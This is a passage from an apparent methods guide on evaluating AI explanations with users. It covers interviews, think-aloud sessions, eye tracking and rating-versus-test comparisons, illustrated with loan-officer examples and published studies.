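If officers who see the AI's recommendation without an explanation make 73 right decisions, a perfect explanation could add only two points. Detecting even that full gain would take about 310 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for two separate groups, if officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.10. If officers were right only 66 times, a perfect explanation could add nine points, and about 16 people per group could be enough to detect that gain, so explanations would be worth testing.

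If officers were right only 60 times, they would do worse than if they approved everyone. An explanation might then raise their score by more than 10 points, but so might telling them that most of these loans are repaid. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

They applied the method to Bansal and colleagues' review tasks and calculated that most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people did badly alone, so there was much more to gain. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points and examples by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, so most of the gain may have had nothing to do with the explanations' content.

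The calculations fit both experiments, but Guo and colleagues made them afterwards. A stronger test would be to predict the results of several new experiments and then run them.

The method also requires an evaluator to put a value on each outcome, and she may find these values hard to justify. In a medical example, Guo and colleagues gave 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a needless one and 0.5 for no biopsy. With these values, the information in patients' records could improve the average result by about 0.12, or roughly 25% of what was possible without it. Other values could change the answer, and a lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would have to recalculate the table above. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of values when the right ones are uncertain.

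Complex cases can make the calculated limit on performance too high. If every X-ray or letter in the records is unique, a program can match each one to its outcome, which makes perfect decisions look possible. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to prevent this, so the estimate depends on the grouping. Officers may also know something that is not in the file, for instance from a conversation with the applicant, and the calculated limit would then be too low. The evaluator can check for this by adding the officers' decisions to the data.

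Readers commenting on Jessica Hullman's blog post about the work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, raised a more basic objection, that explanations have purposes besides accuracy. One argued that professionals who answer for their decisions may refuse to use an AI they cannot review, so explanations could increase its use even if they don't improve decisions. Another gave the example of a loan refusal that the explanation traces to the applicant's lower job security as a trans person. A loan officer might approve the loan for that reason, and the lender's scoring would count the approval as a mistake if the applicant later defaulted. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the scoring leaves out something that matters.

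## Interviews and thinking aloud

A decision task can show that an explanation made no difference, but not why. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that a few participants never noticed the explanations in a prototype. One of them answered "No" when the interviewer asked whether they had seen any. An evaluator who looked only at these participants' decisions might have concluded that the explanations were useless, when the problem was that they did not stand out on the screen.

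### When to interview users

Interviews are most useful when the evaluator does not yet know what the possible answers are. An interviewer can discover concerns and misreadings that the designer of a questionnaire or quiz would not have expected. Interviewers can also ask people after an experiment why they ignored an explanation or made a mistake by following it. Interviews are a poor way to find out how many loan officers misread a chart, or which of two charts leads to better decisions.

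Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, to find out what people want explained. Each interview lasted about an hour and included a short survey listing questions about the app's AI. For every question, most participants said that they knew the answer or were curious about it.

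The interviewers then asked how much effort participants would make to find out. Ten of the 20 said they would make little effort, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". But everyone wanted information that would help them use the app, and eight asked to see how confident the AI was. When shown sample explanations, 14 participants said they would use them to get better at identifying birds themselves. Four of these also hoped to learn how to help the AI, for example by taking better photographs. A designer with only the survey results might have written long explanations of the training data, and few people would have read them.

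These answers describe what people intended to do. The sample explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model. Nobody tested whether the explanations led to better photographs or birdwatching.

### Preparing the questions

In a semi-structured interview, the evaluator works from a guide, a list of topics and questions in a planned order, but can follow up on unexpected answers. A one-hour guide for loan officers with a working prototype might look like this:

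1. The officer describes how she assesses applications and what she does when she is unsure.
2. She says what she would want to know about an AI's recommendation. She has not yet seen an explanation.
3. She uses the prototype to decide on three applications, and says what each explanation shows.
4. She predicts the model's decision on a new application.
5. She compares the prototype with her usual way of working and raises anything the interviewer has missed.

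The second step comes before the third so that the prototype does not influence the answers. Merlin users also described their needs before they saw the mock-ups. Kim and colleagues chose three bird identifications to discuss: a correct one, a mistake that even experienced birdwatchers would make, and a mistake that no person would make. The lender's evaluator could similarly include one sound refusal, one understandable error and one absurd error, since an officer who sees only sound decisions has little reason to question the explanations.

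Most follow-up questions should be neutral, such as "What makes you say that?", "Where on the screen did you see that?" or simply "Can you say more?" Leading questions suggest an answer or assume something the participant has not said:

| Leading question | What is wrong with it | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| "How did the explanation help you decide?" | It assumes that the explanation helped | "How did you reach your decision?", then "What part, if any, did the explanation play?" |
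| "Did you notice that the model penalises long loans?" | It gives away the answer | "What do you think counted most in this decision?" |
| "Would you trust the system more now that it explains itself?" | It shows which answer the interviewer hopes for | "When would you follow this recommendation, and when would you go against it?" |

Published studies contain similar wording. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists the question "Did the AI assistance help you think through the problem?", to which a polite participant will tend to say yes.

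Opinions gathered in interviews do not show whether users understood an explanation, even when the questions are worded neutrally. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure, using a guide based on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Participants widely preferred SHAP charts to counterfactuals and to Anchors, which are rules stating conditions under which the prediction stays the same. They gave reasons such as the charts' intuitive design, but an evaluator would also need to ask questions with right answers to learn whether they had read the charts correctly.

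### From recordings to themes

With the participant's consent, the evaluator records the screen as well as the voice, because "this one pushes it down" means little without the chart. Software can produce a transcript for a person to correct. The evaluator then codes the transcript by attaching a short label to each relevant passage, and groups related codes into themes. Suppose loan officers made these four remarks:

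| Remark | Code | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| "That bar is red, so he should borrow less." | Treats a contribution as advice | Reads the chart as a list of things to change |
| "He needs to get his age bar up." | Suggests changing a fixed feature | Reads the chart as a list of things to change |
| "I open it once I've made up my mind." | Looks after deciding | Uses explanations only to confirm |
| "If it agrees with me, I don't read it." | Skips the explanation when the AI agrees | Uses explanations only to confirm |

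For the Merlin interviews, two researchers drafted a codebook from five transcripts, the whole team revised it, and one person then coded all the data again. The team chose not to calculate agreement between coders, arguing that the codes were interpretations they had reached together. Omitting this calculation is reasonable for a broad theme such as the wish to collaborate with the AI. But if a code records whether someone read a chart correctly, two people should apply it independently and report their agreement as kappa.

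Some researchers now use language models for part of this work. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet code interviews using themes a person had defined, then checked its findings against supporting quotations. This check exposes themes the model has invented, but to find passages it has overlooked, someone has to read at least some of the transcripts in full.

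Researchers usually stop recruiting when new interviews no longer produce new codes, a point they call saturation. Deciding when that point has been reached is partly a matter of judgement, so it helps to set a rule beforehand, such as stopping after three interviews in a row without a new code. Saturation applies only to the kind of people interviewed. Even if ten experienced officers give much the same answers, a trainee may still misread the chart in a way none of them did.

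### Thinking aloud and watching people work

An evaluator can have participants say what they are thinking while they use the prototype, instead of asking them about it afterwards. If they fall silent, the evaluator says "Please keep talking". Asking "Why did you do that?" during a task is riskier because participants may start looking for reasons they would not otherwise have needed.

| Method | What it adds | How it disturbs behaviour |
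|---|---|---|
| Interview after use | Reasons, wishes and comparisons | The officer may tidy up her reasons or invent them |
| Thinking aloud during use | The point at which she hesitates, misreads or gives up | Talking slows her down and may make her more careful |
| Thinking aloud afterwards, while watching a recording of her own work | Comments on work done silently at normal speed | She may have forgotten her reasons, and she knows how the task ended |
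| Observation at the workplace | Time pressure, interruptions and help from colleagues | She may follow the rules more closely while someone is watching |

Timings from think-aloud sessions are hard to interpret. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians each spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP explanations and more than 30 on those from another method, AraucanaXAI. The extra time could mean that the AraucanaXAI explanations were more interesting or harder to read, or that they gave the clinicians more to talk about.

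Observing people at work can reveal explanations given in conversation, which a test of the display alone would miss. Kim and colleagues mention Elish and Watkins's study of Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that predicts patients' risk of sepsis. Nurses monitored the system, and the researchers documented the questions doctors asked the nurses about it. However, evaluators cannot choose which cases come up during a workplace visit. If the model rarely makes a serious mistake, they may spend a week at the lender's office without seeing one.

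In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants could ask ChatGPT any number of follow-up questions but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's explanations gave reasons to believe its answers, but the model may not have used those reasons to reach them.

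ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants submitted the same wrong answer in nine of them. Their average confidence in these answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a correct first answer (5.97). Confidence ratings would therefore not have revealed the mistakes.

Participants' comments and actions showed what made them suspicious. One noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, checked each fact in three more exchanges, and got the right answer. Another was asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. They accepted ChatGPT's answer, which assumed the wrong board size, until they looked at the sources. In a second round, participants repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong.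 They changed only three of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

The researchers then tested these ideas in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them less likely to follow wrong ones. Participants also followed wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. The evidence for this last result is weaker, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain the result.

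### Data scientists who trusted faulty data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, combined observation with interviews to study how data scientists use explanations. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built some of these problems into a set of census records and watched 11 others explore a model trained on those records. Five used SHAP, and the other six used charts from a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

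For one planted fault, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values and produced a sharp peak in predicted income at 38. The researchers asked participants about each fault and counted it as noticed if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests.

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
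|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases are not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 |
| Two features containing the same information | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Their comments help explain why they missed so much. One saw the peak at 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found the same pattern and was satisfied, although the test used the same faulty data. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. No group worked without the tools, so the study cannot show whether the charts made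 participants less alert to the faults.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the other participants did, but was no more likely to voice suspicions about it and about as willing to put it into use. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately say what the score on a chart for a single prediction represented.

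In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study on which Kaur also worked, 12 experts and 11 novices thought aloud while exploring a model with SHAP. On ten multiple-choice questions afterwards, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%. The recordings showed that novices studied every chart and went back to check before answering, while experts skimmed the charts and relied on their intuition. These habits could explain the difference in scores, but the gap of 6.7 points is smaller than its standard error of about 7, so it may have arisen by chance. The researchers' observations about the two groups' habits do not depend on the gap.

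The interviews also helped the researchers identify unsuitable participants. In the first round of recruitment, 400 people had scored highly on a test of AI knowledge. When the researchers began interviewing them, they found most knew far less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited through universities, professional groups and personal contacts instead.

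### Reasons made up afterwards

People can fluently explain a decision without knowing what caused it. A loan officer who refused an application because the AI's recommendation to refuse was already on the screen may sincerely say that she weighed the applicant's credit history. A skilled interviewer will get more detail from her, but her account won't necessarily be more accurate.

Baskerville and colleagues' study shows how far participants' accounts can differ from their behaviour. Ten radiologists, with nearly 15 years' experience on average, each judged how far lung cancer had spread in three patients. They recorded a stage from the scan, then could revise it after seeing a simulated AI's recommendation and again after seeing an explanation. The explanations were heatmaps, plots of features and decision trees. For each radiologist, the researchers altered one recommendation to provoke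 disagreement.

In the interviews, the radiologists described the explanations as useful for confirming or challenging the AI, and most said they would be more likely to adopt a system that had them. But across about 30 assessments, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. The explanations may still have been useful if they confirmed stages that were already right. The usefulness ratings are weak evidence of this, however, because the researchers compared them with the lowest point on the scale, which no rating could fall below.

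An interviewer can check a participant's account of the model by asking her to apply it to a new case. Suppose the officer says that the model refuses long loans and gives little weight to credit history. The interviewer shows her an application for a 12-month loan from someone with a poor credit history and asks her to predict the model's decision. By her account, the model should approve it. If she predicts a refusal, her account does not describe how she makes predictions. If she predicts an approval and the model refuses, she has applied her account consistently but is wrong about the model. Her account and the likely alternatives must lead to different predictions for the case, and several cases are better than one.

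Before running their online quiz, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. The participants saw a credit decision about one applicant, explained in turn by a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. They had two minutes to study each explanation, then answered four questions about the decision and said how they had arrived at each answer.

All nine participants correctly used the counterfactual to say what the applicant could change, but seven also assumed that the features it mentioned had mattered most in the original decision. All nine ranked the features by the shape of the ICE curves, which does not show how much each feature contributed. When they later saw all three explanations together, one participant took the SHAP chart's apparent agreement with the curves as proof that they had read the curves correctly. Clarity ratings would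 have missed these errors because the participants were not confused.

Participants then had to predict a second applicant's score from the explanations of the first applicant's score. They assumed that the first applicant's curves would apply to the second, although an ICE curve describes only one person. With some models this assumption is correct, because every applicant's curve has the same shape. An evaluator should therefore choose a second applicant whose curves differ, so that the mistake leads to a wrong prediction.

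Tests like this should come before any general discussion of the explanation, because that discussion might give away the answers. In *ReTrace*, for example, participants answered nine questions about each piece of a model's reasoning and were interviewed at the end.

### What small samples can find

Critics often object that interview studies with nine or ten participants are too small, which is a fair objection to any claim about how common something is. Seven of Xuan and colleagues' nine participants misread the counterfactual. Even if the nine had been a random sample of credit card applicants, that result would be compatible with anywhere from about 40% to 97% of all applicants misreading it.

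Researchers who use interviews argue that they are looking for kinds of misunderstanding, and that one clear case is enough to show that a kind exists. The chance of finding one depends on how common it is. If 20% of users share a misunderstanding and the interview always reveals it, a random sample of nine people has an 87% chance of including at least one of those users (1 − 0.8⁹). The chance falls to 37% if only 5% share it. An evaluator would need to interview 29 people to have a 95% chance of finding a misunderstanding shared by 10% of users.

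The reply therefore supports the findings researchers report, but not a claim that they have found everything. Real participants are also not a random sample. Xuan and colleagues recruited through flyers on social media, and people who rarely go online may misread the same charts in other ways. An evaluator who can run only ten interviews will probably find more kinds of misunderstanding by choosing people who differ in experience, education and familiarity with credit than by interviewing the first ten who respond.

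## Eye tracking

An eye tracker records where a loan officer looks while she works, so an evaluator can see whether she read an explanation before deciding, after deciding or not at all. In an interview, she may not remember whether she read it, or may not want to admit that she skipped it. However, eye tracking does not show how she interpreted the explanation.

### From camera images to fixations

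Most laboratory trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film them. The light leaves a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this reflection, and software calculates the direction of gaze from their positions. The participant first looks at a series of dots at known positions so that the software can convert gaze directions into points on the screen. This step is called calibration. Webcam trackers estimate gaze from ordinary video of the face, without infrared light, so poor lighting and head movements affect them more.

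The tracker produces a stream of gaze points, called samples. At 90 samples per second, one arrives every 11 milliseconds. When people look at a page, their eyes rest on one spot for a few tenths of a second, then jump to the next. A typical program counts a run of samples as a fixation if they stay close together for a minimum time, such as 100 milliseconds, or nine samples. The evaluator chooses the distance and time limits, and fixation counts from studies with different limits are not comparable.

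The evaluator also draws areas of interest on the screen. In the loan case there would be one around the application (the input), one around the recommendation (the output) and one around the explanation. The software assigns each fixation to the area it falls in. Suppose the officer spends 12 seconds on a file:

| Measure | Definition | Example for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in the area | 8 |
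| Fixation duration | Average length of these fixations, or their total length | 0.3 seconds on average, 2.4 seconds in total |
| Time to first fixation | Time from the file's appearance to the first fixation in the area | 5 seconds |
| Share of viewing time | Total time in the area divided by total viewing time | 2.4 / 12 = 20% |

Papers use "fixation duration" for both the average and the total, so readers need to check which is meant. A long explanation attracts more fixations than a short one, whatever its quality.

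### How large and how far apart the areas must be

The distance between the recorded point and the true one depends on the tracker's error and on how far the participant sits from the screen:

error on screen = viewing distance × tan(error in degrees)

On a screen viewed from 60 cm away, a realistic error is 1 degree (about 1 cm) for a laboratory tracker and 4 degrees (about 4 cm) for a webcam.

If a participant looks at the edge of a bar in a SHAP chart, the recorded point may fall outside the bar by the full error. The area of interest therefore has to extend beyond the bar by that distance on every side. Two neighbouring bars each need this margin, so the gap between them has to be twice the error:

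| | Laboratory tracker (1 degree) | Webcam (4 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on each side | 1 cm | 4 cm |
| Smallest area, around a single number | 2 cm across | 8 cm across |
| Smallest gap between two elements | 2 cm | 8 cm |
| Space for a bar 1 cm high, with margins | 3 cm | 9 cm |
| Bars that fit on a monitor 30 cm high | 10 | 3 |

An evaluator tracking eye movements with a webcam could place the application, the recommendation and the explanation side by side on a laptop screen 31 cm wide. The two gaps between them would take up 16 cm, leaving 5 cm for each. That is barely enough to tell whether the officer looked at the explanation, and far too little to tell which of its bars she looked at.

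These are minimum sizes, because a tracker's stated error is usually an average and many samples will be further off. Recording more fixations does not help if the participant has shifted in her seat and every point now lands 1 cm too low.

For this reason, Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, had to redesign explanations of loan decisions, spreading out the elements of some and cutting the bars in others from seven to six. Evaluators should also recruit a few extra people in case calibration errors make some gaze data unusable. *Do Boxes Affect Exploration Behavior and Performance in Group-in-a-box Layouts?*, a 2026 study of network diagrams, lost six participants' gaze data this way.

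### Dermatologists with and without explanations

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the gaze of dermatologists who were deciding whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The 76 participants each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first saw each image with the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation that named the visual characteristics behind the diagnosis and outlined them on the image. Fifty-one dermatologists took part through a webcam and 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker.

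The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles that a dermatologist diagnosed correctly. It rose from 79.9% with the AI alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. With eight images of each kind, one more correct diagnosis adds 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half a diagnosis per dermatologist. The gain was significant in the webcam group (77.8% to 81.0%) but not in the smaller group with the dedicated tracker (84.0% to 86.3%).

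Participants made more fixations when their diagnosis differed from the AI's:

| Average fixations per image | AI alone, agreed | AI alone, disagreed | With explanation, agreed | With explanation, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 8.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Dedicated tracker | 19.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| Both groups | 14.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign of greater mental effort. Disagreement may not have caused them, because a lesion that is hard to judge will attract both more looks and more disagreement. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a 2025 paper, similarly reports that people's attention to explanations depended on how surprising they found the AI.

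Chanda and colleagues wanted to learn how dermatologists divided their attention between the explanations and the rest of the screen, but their main results report total fixations for each case. Participants made two or three more fixations per image when there was an explanation, but the extra fixations could have been on its text, on the outlined part of the lesion or anywhere else. The counts therefore cannot show whether the dermatologists who improved were the ones who read the explanations.

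The gain in accuracy is not evidence of better understanding either, because the dermatologists could have improved just by following the AI slightly more often. In the cases with gaze data, they agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them, and the AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the wider set of test images.

### What the webcam check supports

One group used a dedicated eye tracker to check the webcam results. With either tracker, disagreement added about five fixations when there was no explanation and six or seven when there was one. But the webcam recorded only 42% to 60% as many fixations as the dedicated tracker, depending on the condition. The webcam gaze analysis also covers only 353 of the 816 cases that 51 people would have judged, while the dedicated tracker's analysis covers all 400.

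The webcam reproduced other results less well. With the dedicated tracker, more experienced dermatologists made clearly fewer fixations, with correlations of −0.78 for the AI alone and −0.61 with explanations. The corresponding webcam correlations were −0.40 and +0.37, and neither was significant. The plus sign may be a misprint, since the correlation for the two groups together was −0.31.

Combining data from two trackers can also hide a pattern. When explanations were shown, participants in each tracker's group fixated slightly more often on harder images (a correlation of 0.13 in both groups). The correlation in the combined data was 0.01, probably because the dedicated tracker recorded far more fixations on easy and hard images alike.

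The check supports using webcams to compare fixation counts between conditions, but it does not show that a webcam can locate gaze precisely enough to tell whether someone is looking at an explanation or at the image beside it. The two trackers also recorded different people. A stricter check would use both trackers on the same person at the same time and compare the results fixation by fixation.

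### Could the repeated images explain the gain?

Every dermatologist saw the AI's output first without explanations and then with them, for the same images in the same order. Chanda and colleagues accept that the first phase may have influenced the second, but think this is unlikely to matter much. They cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, and the average interval was three weeks. Those studies used radiology images, so doctors' memory for skin lesions may be different.

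Participants could have improved without recognising any of the images. By the second phase they had practised the task and knew how the AI's diagnoses looked on the screen. Chanda and colleagues point out that participants may also have been more or less diligent than the first time. Because the average gain was under half an image, even a small practice effect could account for much of it.

The gaze data are only weak evidence against this. People might look less at an image they recognise, and the dermatologists made more fixations in the second phase. But the explanations also gave them more to look at.

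The study could have measured the practice effect with a group that saw the AI without explanations in both phases, or it could have had half the participants start with the explanations. It did neither, so the 2.8 points combine the effects of explanations and practice in unknown proportions.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers relied more on ratings. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with the AI alone. Diagnostic accuracy was also higher with explanations, but not significantly so. The later study showed only the explanation the AI was most confident in, used a more accurate AI and did not ask for ratings of confidence and trust, so it is unclear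 which of these changes, if any, explains the difference in results. Neither study's main measures included a test of what dermatologists knew about the AI.

### Short looks and wrong conclusions

Meza Martínez combined gaze data with ratings and interviews to compare four kinds of explanation for loan decisions: LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors. For each kind, participants saw one approved and one refused application, with the explanation next to a table of the applicant's details. The analysis covers 19 of the 22 people recruited, nearly all of them students.

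Participants spent the least time on Anchors explanations of approved loans. These contained two rules on average, while the counterfactual explanations of approved loans listed nearly 12 changes. The shorter viewing time could reflect the smaller amount of text. Most participants described the Anchors rules as simple in the interviews. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the four kinds of explanation.

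Some of them still misunderstood the rules. Six thought that the system was very strict or that it considered only the features in the rules. One concluded that it was not AI. The model also uses the features that a rule leaves out, and these may determine its output in other cases. Someone with only the gaze data might have taken the short viewing times as a sign that the rules were easy to understand.

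The gaze data were more useful for improving the layout. Participants kept looking back at the table of details while reading the counterfactuals, and looked less at the third counterfactual than at the first two. Some also complained in the interviews that there was too much detail. Meza Martínez therefore suggests showing two counterfactuals instead of three.

The gaze session had no prediction test, but two earlier online rounds did. In the first, 235 people rated their understanding at an average of 5.07 out of 7 and correctly predicted 3.92 of eight decisions, when guessing would give four. In the second, 252 other people rated their understanding lower, at 4.03, but predicted 5.64 decisions correctly. The second group had revised explanations and more similar applications, which probably made the test easier. Even so, anyone judging by the ratings alone would have picked the wrong group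 as the better predictors.

### Explanations that drew attention but did not change decisions

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* reports a 2026 experiment in which 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while deciding whether to accept an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person judged six suggestions with short explanations and six without.

| Average per person | Without explanations | With explanations |
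|---|---|---|
| Time on the advice, including any explanations | 28.3 seconds | 42.3 seconds |
| Fixations on the advice | 156 | 234 |
| Share of viewing time on the advice | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The two changes in share were statistically significant, but acceptance and confidence hardly changed. Dividing the time on the advice by the number of fixations gives about 0.18 seconds per fixation in both conditions, so participants spent longer on the advice because they made more fixations rather than longer ones. This would be expected if there was simply more text to read.

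The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the shift plan. That would be an improvement if the explanations had given planners good reasons to accept or reject the advice, but a problem if planners had stopped looking for mistakes. The gaze data fit both possibilities, and the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but did not establish which ones they should have accepted.

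Another limitation is that one area of interest covered both the advice and its explanations, so the extra time cannot be divided between them. A separate area for each explanation would help, but the explanations were single lines of small text directly below the advice. To separate them, the designers would have had to leave a gap of about 2 cm, which would have changed the layout they wanted to test.

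### Human gaze as a standard for saliency maps

Some researchers instead use eye tracking to score saliency maps. They record where people look in an image, then measure how closely the saliency map matches. The people whose gaze they record don't need to see any explanation.

Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, used this approach to evaluate SIDU, their method for producing saliency maps. Five people looked at 100 photographs for three seconds each and said what object was in them. The researchers blurred the fixations into a heatmap for each photograph and compared it with the maps from SIDU and two other methods, GradCAM and RISE. One score they used for the comparison, the area under the curve (AUC), is roughly the chance that a map gives a higher value to a spot people looked at than to one they did not. Random maps would average 0.5.

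They tested faithfulness separately on 2,000 photographs. With a faithful map, the AI's confidence should fall quickly when a program deletes the highest-scoring parts of the image first, and rise quickly when it inserts them first. The faithfulness figures below are for one of the two image classifiers tested:

| | Match with gaze: AUC (higher is better) | Match with gaze: correlation (higher is better) | Faithfulness: insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness: deletion (lower is better) |
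|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDU | 0.771 | 0.331 | 0.658 | 0.134 |
| GradCAM | 0.683 | 0.271 | 0.629 | 0.154 |
| RISE | 0.639 | 0.197 | 0.636 | 0.135 |

SIDU ranked first on every measure, but the order of GradCAM and RISE varied. GradCAM's maps were more similar to human gaze on both gaze measures in the table, while RISE's maps were more faithful. RISE scored higher than GradCAM on a third measure of similarity to gaze, so their gaze ranking also depends on the measure used. On medical images of the retina, GradCAM's maps were more faithful than SIDU's.

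A match with human gaze does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because the AI may rely on parts of the image that people ignore. The AI in Colin and colleagues' experiment distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. A faithful map would highlight the snow, but people asked to name the animal would probably look at its face. A misleading map that highlighted the face would then score higher than the faithful one.

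The match does not measure comprehension either. Muddamsetty and colleagues' five participants looked at photographs, not saliency maps, and never had to predict what the AI would do. Their gaze shows which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. Finding out whether a map that highlights the same parts helps anyone understand the AI requires a test with users.

Comparing a map with where experts look can still be useful once the map has passed a test of faithfulness. If the two differ sharply, the AI may be using a shortcut, or a real clue that the experts have missed. Researchers are collecting gaze data for medical images and text as well. *GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of experts' eye movements on cancer scans. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024) compares language models' explanations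 with readers' gaze and with the passages that people marked as containing the answer.

### What a long look means

An eye tracker can record that a loan officer looked at the bar for the missing checking account for three seconds, but not whether she found it interesting, was working out what it meant or was confused by it.

Researchers often treat long fixations as a sign of difficulty, as in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a study of labels on AI-assisted news, and *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026). *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding* argues instead that people viewing pictures look longer because they are storing what they see. If so, a long fixation could be a sign of learning.

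The most useful addition is a question with a right answer about the same part of the explanation. The evaluator could ask the officer whether the missing account counted for or against the applicant, or have her predict the model's decision on a similar application:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long look | She was interested, or her effort paid off | She was probably confused or misled |
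| Short look | It was easy to read, or she already knew | She overlooked or misread it |

A comparison group without explanations shows how many people already knew the answer. To tell interest from effort, the evaluator can replay the officer's gaze recording and ask her what she was doing at a given point. Chanda and colleagues recommend adding think-aloud protocols or questionnaires to gaze data, but these methods would miss people who misread an explanation and feel sure they understood it.

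The question should come after the officer has finished with the explanation. But if she has to answer a question after every file, she will start studying the bars to prepare, and her gaze will no longer show how she normally works. One solution is to record her gaze on a first set of files without any questions, then test her on a few of them at the end.

Not looking is easier to interpret than looking. If the tracker was well calibrated and the officer never looked at or near the explanation, she probably learned nothing from it, however highly she rates it afterwards. This can explain why an experiment found no benefit. But dropping the people who didn't look could bias the results, because those who chose to read may be more careful than average.

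## Whether ratings agree with tested understanding

Ratings are quicker to collect than test scores, so evaluators would save a lot of work if the two always agreed. They can check whether the two agree by collecting both from the same people.

Ratings can agree with test scores when individuals are compared but not when explanations are compared, or the reverse. Suppose a lender tests two versions of a refusal letter. People who read letter A answer two more questions correctly, on average, than people who read letter B, but both groups give the same average rating. Within each group, people who score higher also give higher ratings. The ratings would help the lender find applicants who need extra help, but not choose the letter that teaches applicants more.

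### Placebo explanations that satisfied users

The results of *Beyond Satisfaction* nearly fit this pattern. Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people when fictional Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Americans can start at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting brings larger monthly payments for fewer years. An online calculator supplied the best ages.

Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third also received a real explanation, for example, that someone with a long lifespan should wait because the monthly payments will be larger. Another third received a placebo, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest received no explanation. Everyone then chose filing ages for ten new cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy. The right answers came from the calculator, so this worked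 as a forward simulation test.

Participants were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after no explanation. Errors were significantly smaller after real explanations than after placebos (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller than after no explanation (p = 0.073). Bonuses, however, were significantly higher after real explanations than in either other condition (p = 0.036 against no explanation). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so it did not distinguish between errors larger than that. Whether the real explanations taught people more than the right answers alone therefore depends on whether their choices are scored by error or by bonus.

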